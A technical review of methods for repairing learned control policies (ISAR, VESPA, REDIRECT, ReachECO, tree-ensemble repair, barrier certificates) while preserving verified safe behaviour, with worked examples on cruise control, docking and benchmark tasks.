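The new policy should succeed from as many of the failing starts as possible while still succeeding from every start that already works. The old policy meets the requirement to keep the working starts, so the problem always has a solution. Requiring success from every start might make the problem unsolvable.

The robustness of a run measures how well it meets its specification, and is zero or positive if the run succeeds and negative if it fails. In one of the two case studies, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Its robustness is the smallest margin to either limit during the run, so a closest distance of 12 metres to the pipe gives a score of 2, and 9.8 metres gives −0.2.

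Because there are infinitely many starts, Lu and colleagues divide them into small regions and examine each region in two ways. They use a verifier called Verisig to try to prove that every start in the region succeeds, and they simulate 100 random starts from the region. Verisig is sound, so its proofs are valid, but it can fail to prove success for a region where every start succeeds. The algorithm protects regions with a proof and tries to repair regions with at least one failing sample. If a region has no proof and no failing sample, the algorithm does not protect it or try to repair it.

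The algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair or ISAR, takes the failed regions one at a time, starting with the one whose sampled runs have the highest average robustness, on the view that it should be the easiest to fix. For that region, ISAR tries to maximize

E = (mean robustness of the region's failing samples) + λ × (mean log robustness of the protected samples).

The second term is a logarithmic barrier. As a protected run's robustness falls towards zero, the logarithm of that robustness falls without limit, which steers the search away from weights that bring a protected start close to failing. The logarithm is undefined for runs that do fail, so the algorithm substitutes a large negative number such as −1,000.

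The search uses simulated annealing. Each iteration adds a little random noise to all the weights and computes E again. The search accepts the new weights if E has not fallen. If E has fallen, it may still accept them, with a probability that shrinks as the fall gets larger and as the temperature gets lower. The temperature starts at 1 and drops by 5% per iteration, so a fall of 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the beginning and about 0.15% after 50 iterations. Accepting falls early on lets the search escape from weights that no small change improves.

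A final check rejects any candidate under which even one protected sample fails. The barrier alone can't guarantee this because it is averaged over all protected samples. The underwater vehicle began with 141 protected regions and therefore 14,100 protected samples, so one failure scoring −1,000 lowers the mean by only about 0.07. With λ = 1, as in both case studies, a gain of 0.1 metres in the failing region's average margin would outweigh that loss.

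After each success, ISAR simulates the remaining failed regions again, since one repair may fix several of them, and adds the newly fixed regions to the protected set. Verisig runs only before and after the whole search because it is slow. Verifying one region for the underwater vehicle took 233 seconds on average, or about 130 processor-hours for all 2,000 regions. The second case study is Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each pass over its 900 regions took about 490 processor-hours.

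### What the two case studies preserved

Lu and colleagues compared ISAR with two baselines. One used annealing without the barrier or the final check. The other kept both but followed the gradient instead of annealing. (They also asked for the code of Zhou and colleagues' method but did not receive it in time.)

| Method | Underwater vehicle: failed regions repaired | Proven regions lost | Mountain Car: failed regions repaired | Proven regions lost |
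|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps with protection | 0 of 896 | 0 of 141 | 0 of 523 | 0 of 366 |
| Annealing without protection | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 |
| ISAR | 730 of 896 | 0 of 141 | 123 of 523 | 0 of 366 |

The gradient baseline found no step that improved a failing region without breaking a protected start. Protecting the working starts did not reduce the number of repairs on the underwater vehicle, but on Mountain Car the protected search made 66 fewer repairs than the unprotected search, a drop of about a third.

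The zeros in the last row are strong evidence because they come from running a sound verifier on the final network. Each proof covers whole trajectories for the specification's 30 or 110 seconds, so over that time it also covers what the boundary claim would cover for a patch with a region. But the proofs show only compliance with the specification. ISAR accepts a drop in a protected run's margin from 5 metres to 0.1, and it doesn't require the path to stay the same.

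The evidence for the repaired regions is weaker. For the underwater vehicle, the number of proven regions rose only from 141 to 173, so at least 698 of the 730 repairs are supported only by 100 sampled starts each. ISAR draws those samples once and also uses them to guide its search, so they are a poor test of the result. The increase was larger for Mountain Car, at 103 proven regions.

The repair may also break regions that had neither a proof nor a failing sample. The underwater vehicle had 963 of these, nearly half the total, and an owner would probably have described them as working. None of them acquired a failing sample. Mountain Car had 11. After its repair, 400 of the original 523 failed regions should still have contained a failure, but Lu and colleagues list 410. The ten extra regions can't come from the proven group, which lost none. So, unless one of the printed counts is wrong,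 ten of the 11 regions that had passed 100 sampled runs now fail from at least one start.

A region can lose its proof even when the controller still succeeds on every sample tested there. After annealing without protection, the underwater vehicle had 166 regions with failing samples, the same 166 that the search had not repaired. None of the nine regions that lost their proofs contained a failing sample. Verisig may have failed to prove them only because it needed a coarser over-approximation for the new network.

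### Training from the verifier's counterexamples

ISAR uses its verifier only to decide what to protect and to check the result. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trains on the cases that fail verification. Its policies are decision trees, which compare one measurement at a time with a threshold until they arrive at an action. Each action therefore applies in a box-shaped set of states, which makes reachable sets easier to compute than for a neural network.

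VESPA records the actions that led to each reachable set. When a set violates the specification, VESPA runs the model of the system backwards through those actions to find where the set came from. On CartPole, a task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, it goes back ten steps. On Mountain Car with continuous actions, it goes back all 200, because whether the car gets up the hill depends heavily on its first moves.

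Fine-tuning then begins half of its practice runs in these earlier sets and half at the ordinary starts. With D₀ for the ordinary distribution of starts and N traced-back sets B₁, …, B_N, the mixed distribution is

D = (1 − p) D₀ + (p/N) Σ_i Uniform(B_i), with p = 0.5.

Every traced-back set is equally likely to be selected, however small it is, so the policy practises on rare failures that might never occur in ordinary training. The ordinary starts help prevent forgetting, as replay does, although VESPA repeats old situations rather than recorded actions.

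After each round, the verifier checks the candidate. On CartPole, the candidate replaces the current policy if the verifier can prove the candidate safe for at least as many steps as the current policy. On Mountain Car, the candidate must be safe from every start or have a strictly higher proportion of safe start regions than the current policy. VESPA discards a rejected candidate and fine-tunes the current policy again with a different random seed.

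On CartPole, VESPA raised the mean number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7 over 48 runs. A baseline that used the same loop with only ordinary starts (p = 0) took ten rounds to reach 85.2, which VESPA matched after two. The verifier did not prove a policy safe for the full 200 steps in any run, and 40 of the 48 runs stopped because it ran out of memory, so 92.7 is a lower bound.

On Mountain Car, VESPA produced a policy that provably reaches the goal from every start in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for the baseline. Initially, the verifier could prove this for only 55.7% of the start regions on average. Because the 60 runs come from only six distinct policies, the difference between 53 and 46 is less certain than it would be with 60 independent runs, but this doesn't affect the validity of the 53 proofs.

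König and colleagues also show that a high average return is weak evidence of safety. They tested six CartPole policies with near-maximal average returns, where the return is the number of steps before the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, up to 500. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. Some of the six may in fact be safe for 200 steps, but at least two are not. One policy failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A regression test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of finding such a start.

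### What an acceptance rule lets through

Suppose an owner divides the starts into 100 regions and the old policy is safe in 80 of them. Retraining produces three candidates.

| Candidate | Old safe regions kept | New ones gained | Total safe | Higher-ratio rule | Region-by-region rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 85 | accept | accept |
| B | 70 | 15 | 85 | accept | reject |
| C | 79 | 20 | 99 | accept | reject |

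Candidates A and B have the same score, but B fails in ten regions where the old policy was safe. VESPA's rule for Mountain Car compares only the totals, so it would accept either candidate. Preservation in Lu and colleagues' sense allows only A. If the ten lost regions account for 20% of starts in service and the fifteen newly safe ones for 5%, B fails more often than the old policy, even though it is safe in more regions.

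In Lu and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment, annealing without protection increased the number of proven regions from 366 to 485, while ISAR increased it to 469. A ratio rule would have selected the unprotected search, even though it had lost 29 regions that used to be safe.

CartPole's rule is looser still, because the number of verified steps depends only on the earliest violation from any start. If the old policy first fails at step 64 from one corner of the start region, a candidate that first fails at step 70 passes, even if it fails from a different corner from which the old policy was safe for all 200 steps.

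In CartPole, the mean return also fell, from 496 to 423 with VESPA and to 477 with the baseline, and neither safety rule would detect this loss. König and colleagues think this is probably because fine-tuning runs ended at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. The policies became provably safe for longer at the start but performed worse, on average, in later steps. The median return was still 492, so the loss was concentrated in a minority of runs. An owner who cares about the later steps would have to include them in the acceptance rule.

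The 53 fully safe Mountain Car policies can't have lost any safe starts, because they are safe from every start. The choice of rule matters for the other seven runs and for any task where full safety can't be achieved. Using the stricter rule in those cases would need little extra computation, since VESPA already verifies each of 16,384 start regions separately and would only have to compare the lists of safe regions from before and after retraining.

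The stricter rule also has drawbacks. It rejects candidate C, which is safe in 99 regions, because it lost one region. It may also reject a candidate that broke nothing, if a region is still safe but can no longer be proved safe, as seems to have happened with the underwater vehicle. An owner can reasonably accept C, but should then treat the lost region as a new hazard and not count it as part of the old evidence.

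### Retraining a real robot without proofs

No verifier can supply the list of safe regions for a robot arm that works from camera images. In *REDIRECT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repaired such an arm using only fine-tuning and replay. The arm had learned to put one cup inside another from 100 good human demonstrations and 30 flawed ones, in which the operator released the cup badly and sometimes tipped it over. The policy had learned the bad release too.

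REDIRECT compares each flawed demonstration with similar moments in good ones and finds the point where its actions begin to differ most sharply from theirs. Around that point, it keeps the original observations but replaces the recorded actions with a continuation copied from a single good demonstration. The policy therefore learns what to do in the situations where it goes wrong, which fine-tuning on the good demonstrations alone never covers directly.

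Each training step combines a gradient g_e from these corrected cases with a gradient g_r from replayed good demonstrations. REDIRECT scales g_e relative to g_r and then, if the two conflict, removes the part of g_e that points against g_r. For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and the scaled g_e = (−0.5, 1), it drops the −0.5 and moves along (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). This would protect the replayed cases if the steps were very small and followed the gradient exactly. But the optimizer rescales each step, so Zhang and colleagues claim no guarantee. When they replayed the training, 9 of 2,250 steps still moved against the replayed data.

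REDIRECT raised successes on the real arm from 5 in 20 trials to 18 in 20. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations for the same number of updates reached 9, and training a policy from scratch on only the good demonstrations reached 20. REDIRECT took 176.3 seconds of optimization, compared with 13,645 seconds for full training. With another policy on the same task, fine-tuning on good demonstrations reached 15 successes with four times REDIRECT's budget, so a larger budget can make up for much of the difference.

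Simulation gives the clearest evidence about retained behaviour, because the old and new policies could start from identical scenes. Across three tasks, success rose from 68.2% to 90.3%, but the repaired policies failed in 5.0% of the scenes where the old ones had succeeded. Some of those failures may be noise like that found by Abbas and Seraj when they reran unchanged policies. Without replay, that failure rate was 58.6%, and overall success fell to 39.0%. Adding plain replay, with no adjustment of the gradients, cut the failure rate to 8.5%. The rate was 9.7% when the corrections were placed at random points in the demonstrations, so placing them accurately also limits side effects.

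The loss was larger on a block-stacking task whose flawed demonstrations contained three kinds of mistake. REDIRECT lost 12.7% of earlier successes on that task, and fine-tuning on good demonstrations lost 19.6%. A rule that forbids any loss would reject both policies.

The real-arm trials provide almost no evidence about whether the new policy preserved working behaviour, because the old policy had succeeded only five times. Zhang and colleagues instead compared predicted actions on recorded observations. Near the faulty release, the new policy's actions differed from the old ones by an average of 7.4% of their normal range. After the release, the difference was still 3.1%, about twice what plain fine-tuning caused there. The average error against the good demonstrations rose slightly, from 2.38% to 2.84%. Because these comparisons use only recorded observations, they don't show whether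 the arm would still succeed from every cup position it could handle before.

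## Patching a cruise controller from a failed safety proof

Retraining doesn't require the owner to find the wrong action, but it may change every other action. ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, uses a failed safety proof to find actions to change and leaves the rest alone. The name comes from chip design, where an engineering change order (ECO) is a small correction to an existing circuit. Their main test is adaptive cruise control, in which a car must follow another in a single lane without hitting it.

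### A car that is already too fast

Let p be the distance to the car in front, in metres, and v the rate at which that distance changes, so v is negative when the cars are closing. Every 0.1 seconds the controller picks an acceleration a between −100 and 100 m/s², where positive values mean braking, and holds it until the next choice. The car in front keeps a constant speed, so after one step

p' = p + 0.1v + 0.005a and v' = v + 0.1a.

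The limits on *a* are about ten times what a road car can manage, so the numbers below apply to a benchmark rather than to real driving. Suppose the gap is 20 metres and the cars are closing at 60 m/s.

| Step | Coast for one step, then brake fully | Brake fully from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m, −60 m/s | 20 m, −60 m/s |
| 1 | 14 m, −60 m/s | 14.5 m, −50 m/s |
| 2 | 8.5 m, −50 m/s | 10 m, −40 m/s |
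| 3 | 4 m, −40 m/s | 6.5 m, −30 m/s |
| 4 | 0.5 m, −30 m/s | 4 m, −20 m/s |
| 5 | crash | 2.5 m, −10 m/s |
| 6 | – | 2 m, 0 m/s |

In the middle column, the car brakes as hard as it can from step 1 but still crashes just after step 4, so the action to change is the one at step 0. A repair that blocked only actions leading directly to a crash would not take effect until step 4, with half a metre left.

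Under full braking the car needs v²/200 metres to stop, which is 18 metres at 60 m/s. It had 20 metres at step 0 but only 14 after coasting, so from then on no sequence of actions could save it. The losing set is the set of all states from which no sequence of available actions keeps the system safe forever. For this car, it contains every closing state with p ≤ v²/200.

Knowing the losing set makes the owner's problem much easier, because a controller that starts outside the set then only has to choose, at each step, an action that keeps the system outside it. This is a requirement on the controller's inputs and outputs, the kind that the repairs to the collision-avoidance networks could enforce. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use this idea for verification. They start from a set of permitted actions already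 proved safe for the physical system. Their tool, NCubeV, then checks whether a neural network picks a permitted action in every state where the proof applies. If the network does, the closed loop is safe for all time.

For most systems nobody knows the losing set, and computing it exactly may be intractable. ReachECO can start with only the unsafe set and learn part of the losing set as it runs.

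### From a failed box back to an earlier action

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid of boxes, called policy cells, and take one constant action in each. The cruise controllers have 82 intervals for distance and 82 for speed, which gives 6,724 cells of about 2.5 metres by 5 m/s. Within a cell the action is known exactly, so the verifier has to approximate only the motion of the cars.

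The verifier carries boxes of states forward from the starting set, and splits any box that spreads over several cells. For each box it checks that the motion up to the next sample avoids the unsafe set and that the resulting box avoids the known part of the losing set. A box B that fails either check becomes an obligation (B, h), meaning that ReachECO has to find a way of keeping every state in B safe for h more steps. At first h is 1. For h = 2 the condition is

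there is a safe action a₀ from B such that, for every box B₁ that can follow, there is a safe action a₁ from B₁.

The computed set may spread over several cells, each with its own action, so the search has to cover every box that can follow. If the search fails, ReachECO replaces the obligation with one for the preceding box and raises h by one.

In the example, the box at step 4 fails and no action makes it safe. ReachECO tries step 3 with h = 2, then steps 2 and 1, and finally step 0 with h = 5. Suppose it can choose accelerations spaced 20 m/s² apart. At step 0 it finds that 60, 80 and 100 can each be followed by four more safe steps. But if it chooses 60, then even with full braking afterwards, the car is 0.7 metres from the one in front after five steps and still closing at 14 m/s, so it crashes in the next step.

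ReachECO gives priority to small changes, so it may well select 60. The next forward pass finds the later crash, and the search returns to step 0 with h = 6. Now only 80 and 100 pass. With 80, the car stops just under 0.9 metres short. With the whole losing set available, ReachECO would have rejected 60 immediately, because that action leads to a state where the car has 14.3 metres left but needs 14.6 metres to stop.

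ReachECO records losing states during the search. If every candidate action from a box leads into the known losing set, that box is losing too, and ReachECO then tries to prove the same for the whole cell. In Kresse and colleagues' tests with starts within 30 metres of the car in front, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds without recording losing states and 29 seconds with it. Starting from a partial losing set computed in advance cut the time to 11 seconds, and starting from the exact losing set cut it to 3 seconds.

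### When two repairs conflict

A successful search produces a constraint, which stores all the safe continuations it found from that box. Constraints from different failures may conflict because a cell can have only one action. For example, if a car approaching an obstacle must steer left from one box of states and right from another box in the same cell, each repair works alone, but no single action satisfies both constraints.

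ReachECO gives all the constraints to a solver, which looks for one action per cell that satisfies every constraint and stays close to the original controller. If no such assignment exists, ReachECO moves the conflicting obligations back one step, where an earlier change may steer the two boxes into different cells. If the conflict persists back to the starting states, ReachECO returns "unknown".

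After each repair, the verifier resumes from the earliest affected step. It stops when it has checked a chosen number of steps, or when the next reachable set lies inside the current one. In the second case, no new states can appear, so the proof holds for all time. The second case occurred in every cruise-control run of ReachECO.

The verifier also merges boxes that fall in the same cell to save time. A merged box may cover states that none of its parts contained, which can cause a false alarm. ReachECO therefore repeats the failed step without merging before treating the failure as real. This removes false alarms caused by merging, but not those caused by a coarse model of the motion.

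### The patch as a circuit

Write π₀ for the original controller and Q_r for the set of repaired cells. The patched controller is

π'(x) = π₀(x) + Σ_{q in Q_r} g_q(x) Δ_q,

where g_q(x) is 1 if x is in cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction stored for that cell. Since the cells don't overlap, at most one term of the sum is non-zero.

The formula is exact for the controllers introduced in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025). These train by gradient descent, like a neural network, but compile into a digital circuit made mostly of small lookup tables. A measurement is in an interval if it exceeds the lower threshold but not the upper one, and the circuit already tests both thresholds. The patch combines one interval test per variable to recognise a cell, and uses the result to select a correction from memory. If no repaired cell matches, the circuit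 selects a stored zero.

The circuit adds the correction to the controller's integer output, which a final table converts into an action. The patch runs alongside the original circuit and adds no delay. Its correction ends exactly at the edge of the cell, whereas REASSURE's needs a thin band to fade out. As long as the circuit implements the formula correctly, no tests are therefore needed to show that actions outside the cell are unchanged.

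### What the theorems promise

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound, meaning that if it returns a controller as certified, no trajectory from the chosen starting set enters the unsafe set within the certified time. The proof covers the whole patched loop, including the new actions, every crossing of the patch boundary and whatever follows. It also shows that the patch has not made any safe start in the set unsafe. The actions may still be worse in other ways, such as by braking harder than passengers would like.

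The proof depends on a model in which the car in front never brakes, so the certificate gives no assurance if that car does brake. The proof also depends on bounds for the motion between samples, which Kresse and colleagues derived separately for each task. They report using generative AI to help with the first versions and reviewing all such work. An authority relying on the certificate would want an independent check of those bounds.

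A second theorem guarantees that ReachECO always stops if the grid, the list of candidate actions and the time horizon are finite and the solver always finds a joint repair when one exists. Each failure produces a constraint that rules out the current controller, and there are only finitely many controllers. However, 6,724 cells with 12 choices each allow 12^6724 controllers, so the search could still take impractically long. ReachECO may also stop with "unknown".

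The completeness theorem gives conditions under which ReachECO must succeed. Under the same assumptions, suppose some assignment of actions to cells passes the verifier's checks from every starting box, without merging and using the final learned losing set. If the search tries the actions in that assignment, ReachECO returns a certified controller, though perhaps with a different assignment. The guarantee doesn't cover a repair that is safe in reality but can't be proved safe using the over-approximation.

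None of the theorems guarantees that the patch is the smallest possible. Finding the smallest patch is computationally hard even in simple finite games, so the solver spends up to 60 seconds looking for a small change and then accepts the best it has found.

### Comparison on cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers of this type and tested each in 1,000 trial runs. The controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of their runs. After repair, all five were certified for every start within 100 metres in their starting set, which covered about 96% of the closing states from which a crash is avoidable. Mean reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861.

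The experiments compared ReachECO with retraining and with REASSURE, using conventional ReLU networks for three of the comparisons. Only some of the methods were given the losing set. Knowing it turns the repair into a one-step problem, so the results in the first four rows are not comparable with those in the last two.

| Told in advance | Method | Time | States where output changed | Mean change in command (scale −1 to 1) | Added parts | Certified |
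|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing set | ReachECO | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 | 129 lookup tables | yes |
| Losing set | Supervised retraining, same controller type | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 | none | yes |
| Losing set | Supervised retraining, ReLU network | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 | none | yes |
| Losing set | REASSURE, ReLU network | 88 s (repair only) | 1.2% | 0.003 | 2,350 numbers | no |
| Unsafe set only | ReachECO, full braking as the only candidate | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 | 211 lookup tables | yes |
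| Unsafe set only | STLGym, ReLU network | 47 s (repair only) | 41.4% | 0.151 | none | no |

The retrained ReLU networks changed their output in far more states than ReachECO did, but the average change in their commands was no larger, so many of the changes must have been small.

REASSURE changed the least, but this doesn't show that it makes smaller patches in general. Kresse and colleagues repaired only one network with it, and that network was safer to begin with, crashing in 12.7% of trial runs compared with an average of about 25% for the five grid-based controllers.

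NCubeV found the regions where the network chose a forbidden action, and REASSURE patched the controller to brake fully in them. Kresse and colleagues could not verify the patched controller because REASSURE adds its patch as a second network running in parallel, while NCubeV accepts only networks in which each layer feeds the next. The missing certificate is therefore not evidence that the patch is unsafe.

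In principle, someone could rewrite the two networks as one chain of ReLU layers, because the combined function is still piecewise linear, but the result might be too large to verify. The original network already has 256 ReLU nodes, and the largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified has 270. In the worst case, the checking time doubles with every added node. An owner who may need to patch a network should find out beforehand which kinds of patch the verifier accepts.

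STLGym fine-tunes a network with a reward based on the specification, which here was the smallest gap so far in the episode. Kresse and colleagues did five training runs of 200,000 further steps each and tested each one at ten points. In every test, at least one episode that started close to the losing set ended in a crash, so they did not attempt a proof.

ReachECO had an advantage in this last comparison. For starts up to 100 metres away, some searches had to look at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 candidate actions at each step, 11 steps allow about 285 billion sequences, too many to try. Kresse and colleagues therefore limited ReachECO's search to full braking. This made the search manageable, but it relied on knowledge about the task that STLGym did not have. It also made the patch larger, changing 153 cells on average instead of 91.

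### A docking spacecraft and a steering car

Kresse and colleagues' docking task has four state variables, compared with two for cruise control. They describe a spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane. The craft must slow down as it approaches, with a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.2 m/s at the dock. The proof had to follow the craft for more than 850 steps, and it does not cover what happens after the craft reaches the dock.

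| Controller | Safe trial runs from the certified starts | Safe trial runs from a wider circle of starts | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 0.25 h |
| 2 | 100% | 95.6% | 0 | 0.38 h |
| 3 | 75.9% | 96.0% | 3,309 | 1.09 h |

The percentages describe the controllers before repair, and all three ended with a certificate. ReachECO certified the second controller without changing it, although 4.4% of its runs from the wider circle were unsafe. Those unsafe runs began outside the certified starting set, so they don't contradict the proof, but the certificate gives an owner no guarantee for flights that start there.

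The patch for the third controller covered 3,309 of the grid's 689 million cells, about 0.0005%, but it needed about 6,400 lookup tables, almost as many as the original controller's 6,900. A patch that changes very little behaviour can nearly double the hardware an engineer has to test. Without reachable sets to narrow the choice of cells, the patch would have had to correct every safe cell from which one step might break the speed limit. Kresse and colleagues estimate that this would take at least 120,000 tables.

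The controller for a car that steers around two obstacles passed all 1,000 trial runs but failed verification. ReachECO changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, mostly using a lookahead of only one step. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, so the runs cannot show whether the verifier's alarm was false.

The owner could look for a real fault by running many more simulations from the part of the starting set that leads to the failing box. A crash would confirm the fault, but safe runs alone would not rule it out. If the new steering is harmless, keeping the patch is reasonable because the patch makes the proof possible. The change record should then say that the 39 corrections were needed for certification, not that they fixed 39 known faults.

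### Where the method stops

All three tasks have at most four state variables. A grid with 162 intervals per variable has 689 million cells in four dimensions and about 18 trillion in six. ReachECO visits only the cells that the loop can reach, but the reachable boxes also multiply and become harder to bound tightly as dimensions are added. Kresse and Lampert trained controllers of this type that performed about as well as standard networks on five simulated tasks, including one with a humanoid body. A controller that performs well can still be hard to verify in closed loop, and Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.

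The method also requires a patchable controller, so it suits owners who chose one from the start. An owner with an ordinary neural network in service could train a grid-based replacement and patch that, but replacing the controller changes the policy everywhere and would require a full certification.

The other limit is search depth. When the mistake lies many steps before the failure and nobody can suggest good candidate actions, the number of sequences grows too quickly for an exhaustive search. Good candidates were available for cruise control, which has an obvious emergency action, and for docking, where Kresse and colleagues supplied a backup controller that proposed a suitable thrust.

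### Fixing faults in discrete planning policies

The same idea applies when states are discrete and an action may have several outcomes, such as when a truck may slip on an icy road. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, define a fault as a decision in a safe state that may lead to an unsafe one. A state is safe if some policy is certain to avoid failure from it, so the unsafe states correspond to the losing set. Schmalz and Jain, in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, show that the fastest earlier algorithm for deciding whether a state is safe takes exponential time in the worst case, and give an alternative that takes polynomial time.

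The policies are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree sends the state to one of its leaves, which holds a score for every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. Suppose two trees score "drive" at 0.6 and 0.3, and "stop" at 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 0.9 and 0.6, so the policy drives. If it should have stopped, lowering one of the "drive" scores by slightly more than 0.3 corrects the fault. An optimizer finds the smallest total change to the leaf scores that corrects all the known faults at once. If two faulty states share all their leaves but need different actions, it adds a tree that separates them.

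Cascioli and colleagues search for unsafe runs to find faults, fix them and repeat, keeping all earlier fixes in force. Each repair only forbids the faulty action, so the replacement may also be faulty and need fixing in a later round. The loop always ends with a safe policy if it has unlimited time, the set of states is finite and some policy can solve the problem safely. In practice, a verifier proved the final policy safe in 6 of the 21 listed test problems. Most of the others ran out of time or memory.

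Changing a leaf also affects every other state that reaches it. To measure this effect, Cascioli and colleagues built an alternative that adds a separate tree for each fault and changes the score only in that state. On one delivery problem, the original policy was unsafe from every test start. Correcting 11,349 faults through shared leaves reduced this to 1.2% of starts, while correcting the same faults one state at a time left 95.3% unsafe. ReachECO avoids the weakness of single-state corrections because each cell covers a continuous range of states and the verifier checks all the cells the loop can reach.

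The shared leaves also caused the worst side effect. On a block-stacking problem, the policy was unsafe from 1.3% of starts and reached its goal in 91.8% of runs. After the repair of 15 faults, no test start was unsafe, but the policy reached its goal in only 37.3% of runs because it had begun to cycle. The strictly local repair kept the success rate at 92.7% and left 0.9% of starts unsafe. The first repair would have passed if safety were the only check, so the owner would also have to retest whether the policy does its job.

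## Adding a new obstacle: local certificates that must agree at the boundary

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing the reachable sets that ReachECO uses. It is a function that assigns a number to every state, positive for every unsafe state and zero or negative for every allowed starting state. No step of the closed loop may lead from a state at or below zero to a state with a positive number. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) proposed the method for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

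### Why three conditions are enough

Lv and colleagues use a version for systems that move in steps. Let S₀ be the set of allowed starts and S_u the unsafe set. A function B is a barrier certificate for the policy π if, for some constant λ between 0 and 1,

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in S₀,
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in S_u,
3. B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) for every x outside S_u.

Condition 1 means that the system starts at a value of zero or below. Condition 2 means that a state with such a value is not unsafe, so condition 3 applies to it. The next value is at most λ times the current one, so it is also zero or below. The same argument applies to every later step, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

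The constant λ controls how quickly the value can rise towards zero. With λ = 1, it cannot rise at all. With λ = 0.5, a value of −0.4 can rise to at most −0.2 in one step.

The vehicle on a line has a certificate for its old policy, u = 1, and its older unsafe interval, (7.4, 7.6). Let B(x) be 0.1 minus the distance from x to the nearest half-integer (such as 6.5 or 7.5). At the start, x = 0, B is −0.4. Every point in the unsafe interval is less than 0.1 from 7.5, so B is positive there. A step of 1 doesn't change the distance to the nearest half-integer, so condition 3 holds with λ = 1.

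### Rechecking only the patch region

Conditions 1 and 2 do not depend on the policy. Condition 3 depends on the policy only through its action at x, the state being checked. It uses the next state, but not the action the policy will take there. So if a patch changes actions only in R and the unsafe set stays the same, the old checks still hold at every state outside R, and the owner only has to recheck condition 3 inside R.

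For the vehicle, this check gives the right answer for both patches. With u = 2.5, the vehicle goes from 4, where B is −0.4, to 6.5, where B is 0.1. Condition 3 fails at 4, the state where the action has to change, although the crash comes two steps later. With u = 2, the distance to the nearest half-integer stays the same, so condition 3 holds throughout R. The simpler check, which tested only whether the next state was safe, got both patches wrong. The certificate does better because its value at 6.5 reflects what the old policy will do from there.

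In effect, the certificate gives each state a set of permitted actions, and a patch may choose any of them. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states a similar result for continuous time, but requires the controller to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output can change only so fast as the state changes. A patch that makes the output jump at the edge of R violates that requirement. The step-by-step proof never uses continuity, so it doesn't need the requirement.

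A patch can fail this check and still be safe. With u = 2.2 in R, the vehicle visits 4, 6.2, 7.2 and 8.2 and misses both obstacles, but B rises from −0.4 to −0.2 on the step from 4 to 6.2. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) uses a weaker third condition, which requires only that a value of zero or below never leads to a positive one. The patch meets that condition at 4 but fails it at 4.3, which the vehicle never visits. Keeping this patch would require a different certificate.

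The old certificate must also be valid. Neural networks can learn functions that look like certificates but have not been proven valid. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian et al., 2023) repairs such functions by recomputing them only at states that are near the safety boundary and may violate safety.

### What a new obstacle breaks

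The old certificate fails at the new obstacle at (4.9, 5.1), whatever the patch does. Its value at 5 is −0.4, but condition 2 now requires a positive value there. The owner needs a new function, at least near the obstacle.

Lv and colleagues draw a box around the new obstacle and use it as the patch region. The allowed starting states and the old unsafe set must lie outside the box. The system keeps the old policy π and certificate B outside the box. Inside, it uses a new policy π_new and a local certificate B_new, with its own constant λ'. The local certificate must be zero or below wherever the system can enter the box, be positive on the new obstacle, and satisfy condition 3 in the rest of the box.

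The two certificates may use different scales, because multiplying a certificate by any positive number gives another valid certificate. The combined certificate therefore equals B outside the box and αB_new inside it, where the owner chooses the scale factor α. To make condition 3 hold across the boundary, Lv and colleagues require

- on entry: α × (highest B_new just after entry) ≤ λ × (lowest B just before entry),
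- on exit: (highest B just after exit) ≤ αλ' × (lowest B_new just before exit).

Suppose λ = λ' = 1, the lowest B before entry is −0.8 and the highest B_new after entry is −0.3. The entry inequality becomes −0.3α ≤ −0.8, so α must be at least 2.67. If the lowest B_new before exit is −0.5 and the highest B after exit is −1.5, the exit inequality becomes −1.5 ≤ −0.5α, so α can be at most 3. Any α from 2.67 to 3 satisfies both inequalities.

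If the highest B after exit is −1.2 instead, α can be at most 2.4, and no value satisfies both inequalities. Nothing has changed inside the box, so the local certificate is still valid there, but the two certificates can't be combined under this rule.

### When no scale factor works

The system can still be safe when no suitable α exists. In the example, every state just after the system leaves the box has a value of −1.2 or less under the old certificate. From such a state, the old policy avoids the old unsafe set as long as the system stays outside the box. If the system re-enters the box, the local certificate covers it.

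The safety proof by Prajna and Jadbabaie requires only that when a system switches from one certificate to another, a value of zero or below leads to a value of zero or below. The size of the change doesn't matter. The local certificate already guarantees this on entry, so an owner who can't find an α needs to check only that B is zero or below at every state just after exit.

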